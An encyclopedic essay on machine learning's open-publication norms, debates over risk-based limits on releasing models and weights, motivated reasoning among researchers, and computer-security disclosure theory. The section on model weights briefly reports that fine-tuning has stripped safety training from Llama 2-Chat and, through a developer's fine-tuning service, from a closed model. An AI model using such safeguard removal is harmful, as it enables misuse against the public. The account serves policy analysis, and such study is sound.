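# Open-Science Norms and Machine Learning Researchers' Resistance to Risk-Based Limits on Publication and Release

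## How openness works in machine learning and what limits have been proposed

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which researchers build systems that learn from data rather than follow handwritten rules. Its researchers have long shared their papers and code freely, and often the trained systems too. Since the late 2010s, some researchers, companies and governments have argued that developers should limit the release of work that people could misuse. Many other researchers have resisted, arguing that openness speeds up science, lets outsiders check companies' claims and stops a few rich firms from controlling the technology. Many of them also owe their careers and tools to open work, so it is unclear how much of their resistance comes from principle and how much from self-interest.

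### What researchers share

A typical project begins with an idea for a better model, such as a change to how it learns. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community and describes what usually follows. The researchers train a model with the change, compare it with similar models on standard tasks and write a paper of about eight pages for a conference such as NeurIPS. Reviewers judge the paper on its scientific merit. After publication nobody owns the ideas in it, and the authors can ask only that others cite them. Many authors also post the paper on arXiv, a free online archive for papers that may not yet have passed peer review.

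Machine learning papers often come with code and data. The code lets other people repeat the experiment, and researchers usually put it on the software-hosting site GitHub. Most projects use public datasets. Researchers who assemble their own generally share them, though Google and Facebook have kept some for internal use.

The last kind of output is the model's weights, the numbers (there may be billions) that are set during training and determine its behaviour. Scientists can regard the weights as a result, because they are the most exact description of the model and other researchers need them to verify its reported performance. The weights are also a working tool. A reader who wants to rebuild a system from a paper must obtain the code and data and then pay for the training, but anyone who downloads the weights avoids that cost. For GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020,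 Shevlane cited an estimate of about $5 million in computing. AI systems travel the world with what Shevlane calls a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because their makers treat them first as scientific knowledge and only later, if at all, as hazardous machines.

Anyone who has a model's weights can change the model as well as run it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a short period of further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, cites one team that removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing. It also cites a team that stripped the protections from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Keeping weights private therefore does not fully prevent tampering, but it makes tampering more expensive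 and lets the developer respond. The largest models are also harder to misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. A company can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied or make them install a fix. Licences offer little help. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) gave the example of Meta's open-weight models, which the Chinese military allegedly used even though the licence forbade military applications. But releasing weights also has benefits that publishing a paper alone does not. Tse and colleagues listed research into a model's inner workings, private use on local machines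 and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definition used by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open software. The definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also asks for detailed information about the training data, though not for all of the data. Meta's Llama 2 and many other open-weight models don't meet this definition, although people often call any downloadable model "open source". Critics accuse companies of "open-washing" when they advertise openness but withhold what outsiders would need for proper scrutiny.

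### Merton's norms and Mitroff's counter-norms

The belief that scientists ought to share is much older than machine learning. The sociologist Robert Merton (1942) gave the classic account of it in *The Normative Structure of Science*, which describes four norms that scientists teach one another and enforce with approval and blame: universalism, "communism", disinterestedness and organised scepticism. "Communism", which later writers often call communalism, meant common ownership of results. Merton argued that findings grow out of the work of many people, so they belong to the community, and the discoverer keeps only recognition. Secrecy breaks this norm. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished and whom later writers admired for his talent but thought selfish.

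Merton used "disinterestedness" to mean that science as an institution controls its members' motives, whatever they are. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are unusually selfless. Colleagues check results, so cheating seldom benefits the cheater, and only those who publish gain recognition. Even a scientist who cares only about fame therefore has good reason to share. Merton concluded that the dictates of "socialized sentiment and of expediency largely coincide". If he was right, a researcher's gain from openness is weak evidence of whether he or she also believes in it.

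Ian Mitroff questioned whether scientists live by these norms. For *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he spent three and a half years following 42 prominent scientists who studied the lunar rocks. He found fierce competition and strong personal attachment to theories, and proposed that each norm has an opposite that scientists also honour. *Scientific norms and counter-norms*, a set of university teaching notes, reproduces his list, including the four pairs that correspond to Merton's norms.

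| Merton's norm | Mitroff's counter-norm |
|---|---|
| Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it | Particularism: the reception of a claim depends largely on who makes it |
| Common ownership: the discoverer keeps credit and nothing more | Solitariness: the discoverer keeps protective control, and secrecy becomes a "necessary moral act" |
| Disinterestedness: scientists earn satisfaction and prestige by serving science as a whole | Interestedness: scientists earn them by serving their own circle |
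| Organised scepticism: scientists doubt every finding, their own included | Organised dogmatism: scientists believe their own findings and doubt those of others |

Mitroff thought that science needs both sets. His sample was small and drawn from an elite, but later work is consistent with his findings. *Normative dissonance in science* reports a survey of 3,247 American scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. Most subscribed to the ideals, yet on average they thought that other scientists' behaviour broke the norms more than it followed them. None of this research concerned machine learning, but it is a reason to treat statements of support for openness with caution, since scientists can sincerely endorse a norm that they see colleagues breaking. Solitariness is also a poor precedent for withholding work because of its dangers, since the secrecy that Mitroff described protected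 the discoverer's control of a finding, not public safety.

### How the field built its openness

Machine learning researchers fought for open publication before anyone in the field proposed risk-based limits on it. In the 1990s their main journal was *Machine Learning*, which the commercial publisher Kluwer sold by subscription. Leslie Kaelbling of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded a free online rival, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, in the spring of 2000 (Gavaghan, *The future's bright, the future's online*). In October 2001 forty members of the older journal's editorial board resigned together in support of the new one. Michael Jordan circulated their letter in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (2001). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

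In the letter, the signatories appealed to both fairness and authors' self-interest. Institutions paid $1,050 a year for unrestricted access to *Machine Learning*, which the signatories said shut out a potentially much larger community of researchers around the world. They added that authors received none of the revenue and could therefore expect the widest possible distribution in return for their work. At the new journal, authors kept their copyright and the editorial board controlled the website.

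Robert Holte, the older journal's executive editor, disputed the premise in *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation* (2001), saying that its articles were already open to everyone. Kluwer put them online for free from acceptance until they appeared in print, and authors could post them on their own pages at any time. If that is correct, the dispute was partly about who should run the field's main journal. The new journal still prospered, and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, one of the forty, later called it the most prestigious place for long papers on machine learning.

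Dietterich led the next campaign, against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that the publisher of *Nature* had announced for January 2019. On 28 April 2018 he released a petition whose signatories promised not to write, review or edit for it. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) counted 2,160 names within three days. *Boycott highlights AI's publishing rebellion*, a news report, put the number at about 3,000 by 15 May and traced the field's attitude to the hacker culture of early computer science. Dietterich argued that fees exclude students and staff at poorer universities, and that free access lets anyone in the world contribute. The journal replied that selective editing costs money and that spreading the cost among many readers was fairer than charging a few authors.

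A reader commenting beneath the Retraction Watch article observed that some of the people protesting against publishers had taken jobs at Google or Amazon, where their work could become company property, and that this seemed to trouble them less than a subscription fee. An anonymous comment doesn't prove anyone's motives, but the protests were selective. The campaigns of 2001 and 2018 concerned the price of reading papers, and signing did not commit anyone to publishing code, data or weights.

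Sharing code developed as a separate custom, which conferences encouraged. The 2021 NeurIPS policy described submitting code as best practice, and reviewers looked favourably on papers that linked to it. But *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) noted that few researchers or laboratories always published systems that others could run, and that they often held things back for practical or commercial reasons. Openness in machine learning is a strong expectation with many tolerated exceptions. As far as Shevlane could discover, nobody had tried to reorganise it around risk until 2019.

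### Limits proposed on grounds of risk

Most proposals fall between full publication and complete secrecy. Whittlestone and Ovadya sorted them by what researchers release, when they release it and to whom.

The mildest proposals change only the timing of release. Researchers can delay publication while others prepare defences, as is common in computer security, or they can use staged release, publishing smaller models before larger ones, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Other proposals change what is released. A laboratory can publish a paper but withhold the code or the weights, or it can make the model less dangerous before releasing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends filtering hazardous material out of the training data and, before release, testing what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained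 it to cause harm.

Limits on who receives a model go further. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a controlled interface. OpenAI did this with GPT-3. It set rules, such as a ban on targeted political messaging, and monitored use so that it could cut off users who broke them. OpenAI also sold this access, so the arrangement served revenue as well as safety. Özcan and colleagues suggested a middle course for models that are risky but scientifically valuable, which would let only researchers with checked credentials download the weights. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work this way.

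Each of these options requires someone to decide which work needs it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on misuse, asked whether research in especially sensitive areas, such as digital security, should undergo a risk assessment before publication. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes pre-publication review more broadly, as a strong norm or policy of holding "informed, substantive, and serious" discussions about the ethical implications of publishing. Google said in 2019 that it reviewed its research for possible abuse before sharing it. Whittlestone and Ovadya also raised the possibility of assessing projects before they begin, as ethics boards do in medicine, but conceded that this is difficult because so much AI research produces general abilities with many uses.

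Governments have been slower to act. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them. The European Union went further with its AI Act. A voluntary code of practice under the Act, published in July 2025, advises developers of all general-purpose models, open or closed, to take core safety measures before release. Özcan and colleagues found that neither the United States nor China then had binding rules for the particular dangers of advanced open-weight models.

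The case for treating open models differently has become more pressing as they have improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. Tse and colleagues proposed that open-weight developers should act on warning signs earlier than closed developers, because open-weight developers cannot add safeguards later. They limited this proposal to models near the frontier of ability to avoid burdening everyone else. One of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, is a Chinese company that releases open models, so support for limits does not come only from firms with closed models.

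### Principle, self-interest or both

People can disagree about these limits in good faith. Whittlestone and Ovadya traced much of the dispute to differing beliefs about whether misuse is a greater danger than the concentration of power, whether withholding work achieves anything when another group may soon publish the same thing, and how soon far more dangerous systems will arrive. For example, a researcher who thinks others will inevitably reproduce a result has reason to oppose delaying its publication.

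Companies can have commercial reasons for either openness or secrecy, however. Özcan and colleagues observed that a company may give models away both because it believes in open science and because free models increase demand for its other products. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* proposed more caution, but also warned against using fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that is really meant to gain a competitive advantage. A company's declared position is not always a reliable guide to what it releases. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* places OpenAI among the supporters of closed frontier models, yet OpenAI has also released open-weight models.

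Principled openness here means support for open release that a person would keep even if it went against their interests. Self-interested openness depends on what the person gains, though they may not realize this. A researcher can have both motives. They may believe that knowledge belongs to everyone and also need other people's models for their next paper, and they may never have had to find out which matters more to them.

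## How principle and self-interest could be told apart

Asking machine learning researchers why they support openness would not settle the question, because people often cannot see how their interests affect their judgement. Decades of psychology experiments suggest how a sincere person can come to believe something convenient, but also how hard it is to prove that the person believes it because it is convenient.

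### Motivated reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer to a question, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. She argued that people with directional goals still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot find one. But their search is biased, because they recall the facts and rules that help their case and don't notice that a different goal would have brought different ones to mind. Kunda called the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she took from earlier researchers. On this account, a researcher who would lose from a limit on releasing models could sincerely find the arguments for the limit weak.

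Kunda tested the idea by giving people an article that described caffeine as risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risks as serious. Among men, consumption made no difference. In a later experiment by Sherman and Kunda, participants read that caffeine either helped or hindered the progress of a disease. Those who had reason to dislike the finding were less persuaded and listed fewer strengths in the study's methods, but they could still tell the study's stronger features from its weaker ones.

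Critics had objected in the 1970s that such results could arise without wishes. Smokers, for example, were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, but they may already have thought smoking fairly safe. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, a person combines a starting belief (the "prior") with the strength of the new evidence, so two unbiased people with different priors can reasonably disagree about the same study. Kunda accepted that this objection applied to many studies. Her caffeine experiment was partly an answer to it, since men presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine as women but had nothing to fear from the article.

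Randomised experiments do not automatically solve the problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticised two common designs. In one, experimenters describe the same research methods to everyone but vary the conclusion, so that it pleases some readers and annoys others. In the other, they vary which political party endorses the information. Either change can affect people's reasoning for reasons other than what they wish were true. For example, a surprising conclusion can make a reader doubt the methods that produced it.

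Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this difficulty by giving people messages from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on topics such as crime and immigration, each time choosing a number that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or that it was lower. The message came either from a source that was always right or from one that was always wrong, and participants had to judge which. By their own estimates, both sources were equally likely to send either message, so its content was no clue to the source. Thaler described their reasoning with an equation:

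log-odds after the message = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio + φ × (appeal of the conclusion)

The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the message is from each source, equals 1 here, so its logarithm is zero. The number φ measures a person's susceptibility to motivated reasoning and is also zero for a strict Bayesian. Participants nevertheless rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics, and the main findings held in a new sample a year later.

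This is strong evidence of motivated reasoning, though Thaler did not alter anyone's motives. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reported that scholars now mostly agree that experimenters must alter motives to separate the effect of people's wishes from that of their prior beliefs, and argued that nobody had yet done this cleanly.

The research is also hard to apply to openness because the motive in Thaler's experiment was party loyalty, not personal gain. A researcher who believes on principle that knowledge should be free would like the risks of sharing it to be small, too. Evidence that supporters of openness underestimate those risks would therefore not show that they do so to advance their careers.

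Scientific training does not prevent motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan pointed to research in which expert scientists sometimes judged evidence by whether they wanted its conclusion to be true. But careful thinkers are not necessarily more prone to this than others, though some have feared they are. *Bayesian or biased?* reports that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up with political beliefs closer to an unbiased Bayesian standard.

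### Conflicts of interest among sincere people

Auditors have an unusually clear conflict of interest because they must impartially judge the accounts of the companies that pay them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals in such positions are often unaware of how compromised they have become.

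Later experiments supported the idea. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked 139 professional auditors to judge five ambiguous accounting cases. Some read that the company had hired them, and others that they worked for an outside investor, though the employers were imaginary. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

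In a second experiment, volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company and then gave a private estimate of its value. They earned a bonus if this estimate came close to that of a panel of experts, who valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' agents put it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. How the agents were paid had no significant effect on these private estimates, and even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from the sale price, gave estimates that favoured their client.

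Loyalty can bias people who have no money at stake. A machine learning researcher who owns no shares in any company may still lean towards the view of colleagues who depend on open models, and a list of financial ties would miss this. The same is true of someone who works among people worried about AI risk.

Expert witnesses in court are a closer parallel, because they can have their own beliefs about an issue while being paid by one side. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, described an experiment by Murrie and colleagues in which forensic experts scored the same offenders' risk of future violence or crime from the same files. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them gave scores up to 0.85 standard deviations higher than those who thought they were working for the defence. Since the experimenters varied only the employer,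 working for one side must have affected the experts' judgement.

Neal's own survey found that beliefs can also influence which jobs people take. Of 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty, 68% would take capital cases from the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would take none. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. On average, this 9% opposed capital punishment more strongly than the others did.

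Companies can make use of this sorting. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, discussed "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it, without interfering in their work. The money helps these scientists publish and win promotion, so their views become more prominent and the balance of opinion in the field shifts, even if everyone involved is sincere. Selection may partly explain a finding from nutrition science, cited in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), that studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as those without industry money to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. Researchers working on language-processing AI may be especially exposed, because they increasingly rely on companies for data and computing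 power.

Disclosure statements reveal only part of these ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in prominent journals and found that 49% had at least one author with recent links to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but that a reader could identify a link from the article itself in only 20%. The team defined links broadly, including co-authorship with a company's employees. Papers with links were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. The team could not show that company money caused the difference.

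People are also better at seeing bias in others than in themselves. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes surveys in which forensic evaluators showed this tendency and experts named willpower and introspection as remedies for bias. Even a researcher's honest assurance that money or career plays no part in their views is therefore weak evidence.

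### Six tests

Better evidence comes from what people do when their principles and interests conflict. The table lists six tests for supporters of openness and the equivalent tests for supporters of limits, who may also gain from their position. A company that sells access to a closed model benefits if others cannot give theirs away, and a researcher who studies AI risks may win funding more easily when people think those risks are large.

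| Test | Principled supporter of openness | Self-interested supporter of openness | Principled supporter of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost:** does the position cost the person anything? | Shares work even when this means losing money or a lead over rivals | Shares when it is cheap or profitable | Withholds risky work even when publishing would bring credit or sales |
| **Unwelcome cases:** does the person apply the rule where it hurts? | Releases his or her own most valuable data and code | Finds exceptions for his or her own work | Accepts limits on his or her own models as well as on competitors' |
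| **Changed incentives:** does the position survive a new job or funder? | Keeps it | Moves towards the new interest | Still asks for limits once they threaten his or her own work |
| **Different stakes:** do groups with more to gain hold different views? | Support is similar among equally informed people | Support rises with what people stand to gain | Concern is similar whether or not people profit from limits |
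| **Contrary evidence:** can the person say what would change his or her mind? | Names a finding that would justify a limit, and accepts it if it comes | Asks for more proof each time | Names a finding that would justify lifting a limit |
| **Even standards:** does the person judge both sides' evidence alike? | Finds the same faults in welcome and unwelcome studies | Finds faults mainly in unwelcome ones | Does not excuse weak studies that report danger |

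A sacrifice is evidence of principle only if it was real and the person expected it. The forty editors who left *Machine Learning* in 2001 moved to a rival journal that gave editors more control, so it is hard to say whether they lost anything. A student who posts code because everyone in the laboratory does so gives up even less.

The reader who noted that some opponents of journal fees had taken jobs at Google or Amazon in effect applied the test of unwelcome cases. But exceptions can be principled, as when a researcher who normally shares everything withholds medical records to protect patients. In such cases it helps to ask whether the researcher would allow a rival to make the same exception.

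Studying researchers whose incentives change comes closest to the experiment Merola wanted, because the person stays the same while the motive changes. But in practice, a new job also brings new information. Someone who joins a company that builds advanced models and then starts to favour limits may have been influenced by the salary or by seeing something alarming. A change of position reveals more about motive when its date is known and the new employer's interests and the new information favour opposite views.

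Comparing groups with different stakes follows the logic of Kunda's caffeine experiment. The ideal comparison group knows as much as the interested group but has nothing to gain, like the men in that experiment. Comparing survey answers from academics and company staff only partly meets this standard, because the two groups have seen different things and also stand to lose different things. A better comparison would be between academics in the same field who need downloadable weights for their research and those who do not.

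It is difficult to measure whether people judge all evidence by the same standard, for the reason Tappin and colleagues gave. Kunda wrote that bias can be seen only when people with opposite goals judge the same message, or when people with the same goal judge messages with opposite conclusions. One could show supporters of openness two equally rigorous studies of marginal risk, one finding that an open model greatly helps would-be attackers and the other finding that it adds nothing to what they could already do. If the supporters criticised only the study that found a large effect, this would suggest bias, but they might also have had good reasons to expect no effect.

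The tests of contrary evidence and consistent standards detect closed-mindedness better than they detect self-interest. A dogmatic but principled researcher who regards publication as a right may be unable to name any evidence that would justify a limit, yet be willing to lose a job defending that right. A self-interested researcher can name a reasonable threshold for accepting limits because they are confident that no model will ever reach it.

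### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows why the tests differ in value. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that an observer knows nothing about a researcher and gives even odds that his or her support for openness is principled or self-interested. Suppose also that 90% of principled researchers and 95% of self-interested ones would oppose a proposed limit on releasing weights. The researcher then opposes it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he or she is principled becomes

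(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49.

An observer learns almost nothing about a researcher's motives from an action that nearly all researchers would take, whether out of principle or self-interest. For example, a petition against a limit on publication might be a useful measure of opinion, but even a thousand signatures would be little help in judging why people signed.

Now suppose that the researcher has a chance to share something at a serious personal cost, and that 50% of principled researchers but only 10% of self-interested ones would do so. If the researcher shares it, the probability of principle rises from 50% to

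(0.5 × 0.50) ÷ (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.83.

A refusal would be weaker evidence and would not show that a researcher's principles are false. Half of the principled researchers and 90% of the self-interested ones would refuse, so the probability that a researcher is principled would fall only to about 36%.

The same reasoning applies to supporters of limits. When a company with a closed model calls for restrictions on open ones, an observer learns little about its motives, because it would probably take that position whether it was acting on principle or out of self-interest. The observer learns much more if the company supports a rule that delays its own next product by six months and spares its competitors.

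### Where the tests fall short

The example sorts people into two groups, but most probably have both motives. Conflicts between principle and interest also vary in size. A researcher might give up a consulting fee, but not a permanent job, to publish a dataset. Asking how much people would give up for their principles may be more accurate than asking whether they have any. If Merton was right about how science rewards sharing, many researchers will never have faced a choice that could be used to answer either question.

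People also choose jobs that fit their beliefs, as Neal's forensic psychologists did. Someone who already believed in open science may join a company that releases its models, and someone already worried about catastrophe may join an organisation that campaigns for limits. Their opinions would then match their interests even if the job had changed nobody's mind. Statements a person made before taking the job can help to show whether the belief came first. They are less useful for ruling out industrial selection, because an employer may have hired the person because of those statements.

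Machine learning researchers admire colleagues who share their work, so a release that seems to go against a researcher's interests may later bring citations and invitations. A company that withholds a model may likewise gain a reputation for responsibility. If 30% rather than 10% of the self-interested researchers in the worked example would make such a release for the sake of their reputation, observing it would raise the probability that the researcher acted on principle only to 62.5%.

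Even reliably knowing someone's motives would not show whether that person was right. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, describes the mistake of judging whether a claim is true solely by where it came from. The circumstantial ad hominem is a closely related mistake, which dismisses a position by alleging that its holder has a selfish motive. Suppose an investor in open-model companies says that withholding a certain model is pointless because others will reproduce it within months. The investment does not affect how quickly others can reproduce the model.

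Textbooks usually treat such attacks as irrelevant to the merits of a position. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* disputes this view, and Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* allows that arguments of this type have legitimate uses. Motive is relevant when others have to take someone's word for something. If the same investor reports that private tests found the model harmless, the investment is a good reason to ask for the test results.

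*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues that called for evidence-based AI policy. It reports that five of the article's seventeen authors had undisclosed commercial affiliations, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. The complaint is fair, because readers who relied on the authors' expertise had reason to want this information. But the missing disclosures do not show that governments already have enough evidence to regulate. Readers could also ask what the critics stood to gain from regulation.

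Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examined how often people can rationally keep a belief by attributing bias to those who reject it. In the dispute over openness, supporters of limits can cite careers built on free models as evidence of bias, and supporters of openness can cite profits from closed ones. If the two charges are equally well founded, neither side has gained a reason to prefer its own view. Kahan warned that seeing motivated reasoning only in one's opponents may itself result from motivated reasoning.

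## Arguments from computer security about secrecy and disclosure

Machine learning researchers who oppose limits on publication have borrowed many of their arguments from computer security, where experts have long disputed whether secrecy protects a system or only hides its faults. If those arguments also hold for AI, a researcher could oppose limits on the merits rather than out of self-interest.

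### From Kerckhoffs's principle to coordinated disclosure

In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers, one of which became Kerckhoffs's principle. It holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is a small secret, such as a long number, and is easier to change after a leak than the whole system, which an enemy will probably capture or work out eventually. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find mistakes in it. Security experts use the phrase "security through obscurity" to criticize systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work.

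Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, is a rule for designers and does not require people who discover a weakness to publish it. It applies poorly to AI models because a model's weights have no separate key to keep secret. It applies better to the safeguards around a model, since a filter that blocks dangerous requests only while nobody understands it will probably not last.

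People who found a flaw in a program used to tell its maker privately and wait, often with no idea how long a fix would take. In the 1990s many lost patience and began to post full details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. This practice, known as full disclosure, embarrassed companies into acting and let users protect themselves, but it also informed attackers at the same time. Coordinated disclosure was a compromise. The finder tells the maker first and publishes after an agreed delay, conventionally 90 days, because without a deadline the maker would have little reason to hurry.

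### Swire's account of who benefits

Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that both can be right. Disclosure can help both attackers and defenders, and the size of one effect does not determine the size of the other. There are therefore four situations, depending on whether each effect is large or small.

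| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that anyone can easily look up | Open source: program code that many outsiders can inspect and repair |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of land mines | Information sharing: warnings that should reach trusted defenders only |

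Secrecy works best against a first attack. A covered pit may catch the first soldier who crosses it, but the soldiers behind him will walk round it. Attackers on a computer network can try thousands of times with little effort, learn from each failure and tell one another what they found, so they soon discover a hidden defence. Swire represented these factors as variables, including how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) pointed out that he ranked them only as high or low, so the model is useful for organising an argument but not for calculating an answer.

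Swire concluded that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ in kind. Dave Aitel, who worked at a security company, told him this was wrong, because people notice when someone steals a chair but may never notice when someone breaks into their computer. His objection also applies to open-weight models, because a developer who releases weights cannot normally see how people use them and so may not learn of an attack.

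In a later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separated the effect of disclosure on security from its effect on the discloser's business. A software company may publish a standard because openness attracts customers, or keep a design secret because rivals would copy it, regardless of the effect on security. The company's choice is therefore evidence of its motives mainly when security and business considerations conflict.

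### How often other people find the same flaw

Whether secrecy is futile depends partly on how quickly others discover the same thing, and researchers have measured this for software flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied data from 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. All of them used "zero-day" flaws, which had no public fix when the exploits' owners acquired them. For a given stock of such flaws, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% after a year. According to CyberScoop, the study's figures were 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

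A Harvard study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), found more overlap. It examined records of more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted a flaw as rediscovered only if two different parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. For both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. The team had published higher figures for Chrome and Firefox a few months earlier, but lowered them after checking the records by hand and removing duplicates that Google's automatic testing had created.

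The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. RAND's came from people who meant to use them and had reason to choose ones that others would miss. Many of the Harvard team's came from programs that pay outsiders to find bugs, where several people may have been searching in the same place. Neither study could observe how often hostile governments find flaws and keep them secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised this problem with the RAND study and added that its dataset was small and perhaps unusual. Both studies predate AI systems that can search code for flaws, which may have made independent discovery more common.

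Even so, the figures are evidence against the slogan that attackers already know. Most of these flaws stayed unknown to others for at least a year, so publishing them would have given most attackers new information.

### A worked example

Whether publishing does more good than harm then depends on how soon a fix arrives. Suppose that attackers who know of a flaw do 100 units of damage a month until users are protected. The damage figure is invented, but the chance that outsiders find the flaw comes from RAND and is 5.7% over a year. If they are equally likely to find it at any time, they will have six months on average to exploit it. Keeping quiet for a year, with no fix, therefore causes expected damage of

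0.057 × 6 × 100 ≈ 34 units.

If the person who finds a flaw publishes it at once, all attackers learn of it immediately and do 100 units of damage for every month that the fix takes. Publishing leads to less damage than silence only if the fix reaches users within about ten days. The table compares three policies over one year.

| Policy | Fix takes a week | Fix takes 90 days | No fix exists |
|---|---|---|---|
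| Tell nobody | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Publish at once | 23 | about 300 | 1,200 |
| Tell the maker, publish after 90 days | under 1 | about 1 | about 900 |

Coordinated disclosure limits damage best when a fix is possible, because the maker can work on it while few attackers know about the flaw. If no fix is possible, the disclosure deadline only postpones most of the damage, and silence is safer than either coordinated disclosure or publication. But if attackers already know about the flaw, they can do 1,200 units of damage even when everyone else stays silent, and publication cannot increase that. Much of the argument about AI is therefore about whether the risks from a piece of research can be fixed and how much attackers already know.

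### Whether AI research resembles a software flaw

OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. Critics of the staged release also drew on computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought the ideas borrowed from that field were especially convenient for people who wanted prompt and full publication. They described how Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a similar model, he acknowledged dangers but cited them as a reason to make the models accessible. The change in his reasoning could be motivated reasoning, although he may also have learned more about the risks in the meantime.

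Shevlane and Dafoe proposed examining how publication helps both attackers and defenders. They first asked whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to produce it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. An original insight is most useful to experts who nearly reached it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train the model. A government that runs disinformation campaigns may need none of these, but Shevlane and Dafoe warned against judging by the most capable attacker when many others have less talent and computing power.

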